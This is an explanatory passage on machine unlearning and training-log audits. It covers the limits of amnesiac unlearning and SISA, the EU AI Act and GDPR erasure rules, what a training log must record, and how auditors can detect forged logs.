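Subtracting a batch's whole update also removes the contributions of the other examples in that batch. In the four-example batch, this returns the weight from 2.05 to 2, while subtracting only example 1's share would give 1.975.

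The amount of training lost grows quickly with the number of deletions. In random batches of 128, deleting 1 per cent of the examples affects about 72 per cent of the batches, so the program would subtract most of the parameter updates.

Subtracting an example's stored update also doesn't undo its effect on later steps, which were computed from weights the example had already changed. In the earlier calculation, 50 later steps reduced the effect of an example's +1 update to 0.005. Subtracting the full 1 would leave the weight 0.995 below where it would have been without the example.

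Batches of one would solve the first problem but not the second. With momentum or AdamW, traces of the deleted example also remain in later updates, which the program stores under other batches. Thudi and colleagues point out that the deleted data still influenced some of the decisions that led to the final model. Amnesiac unlearning is therefore an approximation that needs testing against retraining without the deleted data.

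SISA is a safer way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. It trains separate models on separate parts of the data, much like the separate experts described earlier, and combines their predictions. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the model that used the deleted example.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The summary covers sources, such as the main data collections, but doesn't have to list every work. It might show that a developer used a news archive, but not what one article contributed to the model.

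The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances. The article that grants this right to erasure doesn't mention trained models or prescribe a method of unlearning. Suliman and colleagues call unlearning the only adequate way to respond without discarding the model, but that is a technical view rather than a legal ruling.

Neither provision requires developers to attribute weight changes to individual examples. But an erasure request concerns one person's data, so a developer who claims to have removed that data from a model may still need evidence about individual examples.

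### What a log must contain

What the log has to include depends on the question.

| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Do the logged data reproduce the weights? | Starting weights and their seed, checkpoints, batches in order, optimizer state and settings, all random choices, software, number format and type of processor |
| Do the logged data include a disputed text? | The data, or a searchable copy that the auditor can inspect |
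| Did the developer change the log later? | Commitments to the data, batch order and checkpoints, published before the dispute |
| Did the developer retrain without an example? | A second complete log that starts from new random weights |
| What was the example's share of an update? | The weights at that step, the full batch and the optimizer state |
| How did the example affect the finished model? | Everything needed to replay the run without it |

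A developer could train on the disputed data before the log begins, so the auditor has to confirm that the logged seed produces the starting weights.

Early commitments stop a developer from rewriting the log once a dispute begins, though not from forging it during training. They also help with deletion requests. If the log of a supposed retraining has almost the same checkpoints as the original, the developer probably forged it, because real retraining would usually move the weights away from the original path.

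An auditor who repeats only a random sample of training steps may miss the forged ones. In a run with 35 epochs, a developer has to forge about 35 steps to hide one example, and an auditor who repeats a tenth of all steps has a 97 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. If a run of 420,000 steps used the example only once, an auditor who repeats 1,000 steps has a 0.24 per cent chance of checking the one forged step. The auditor would have to repeat the entire run to be certain of checking it.
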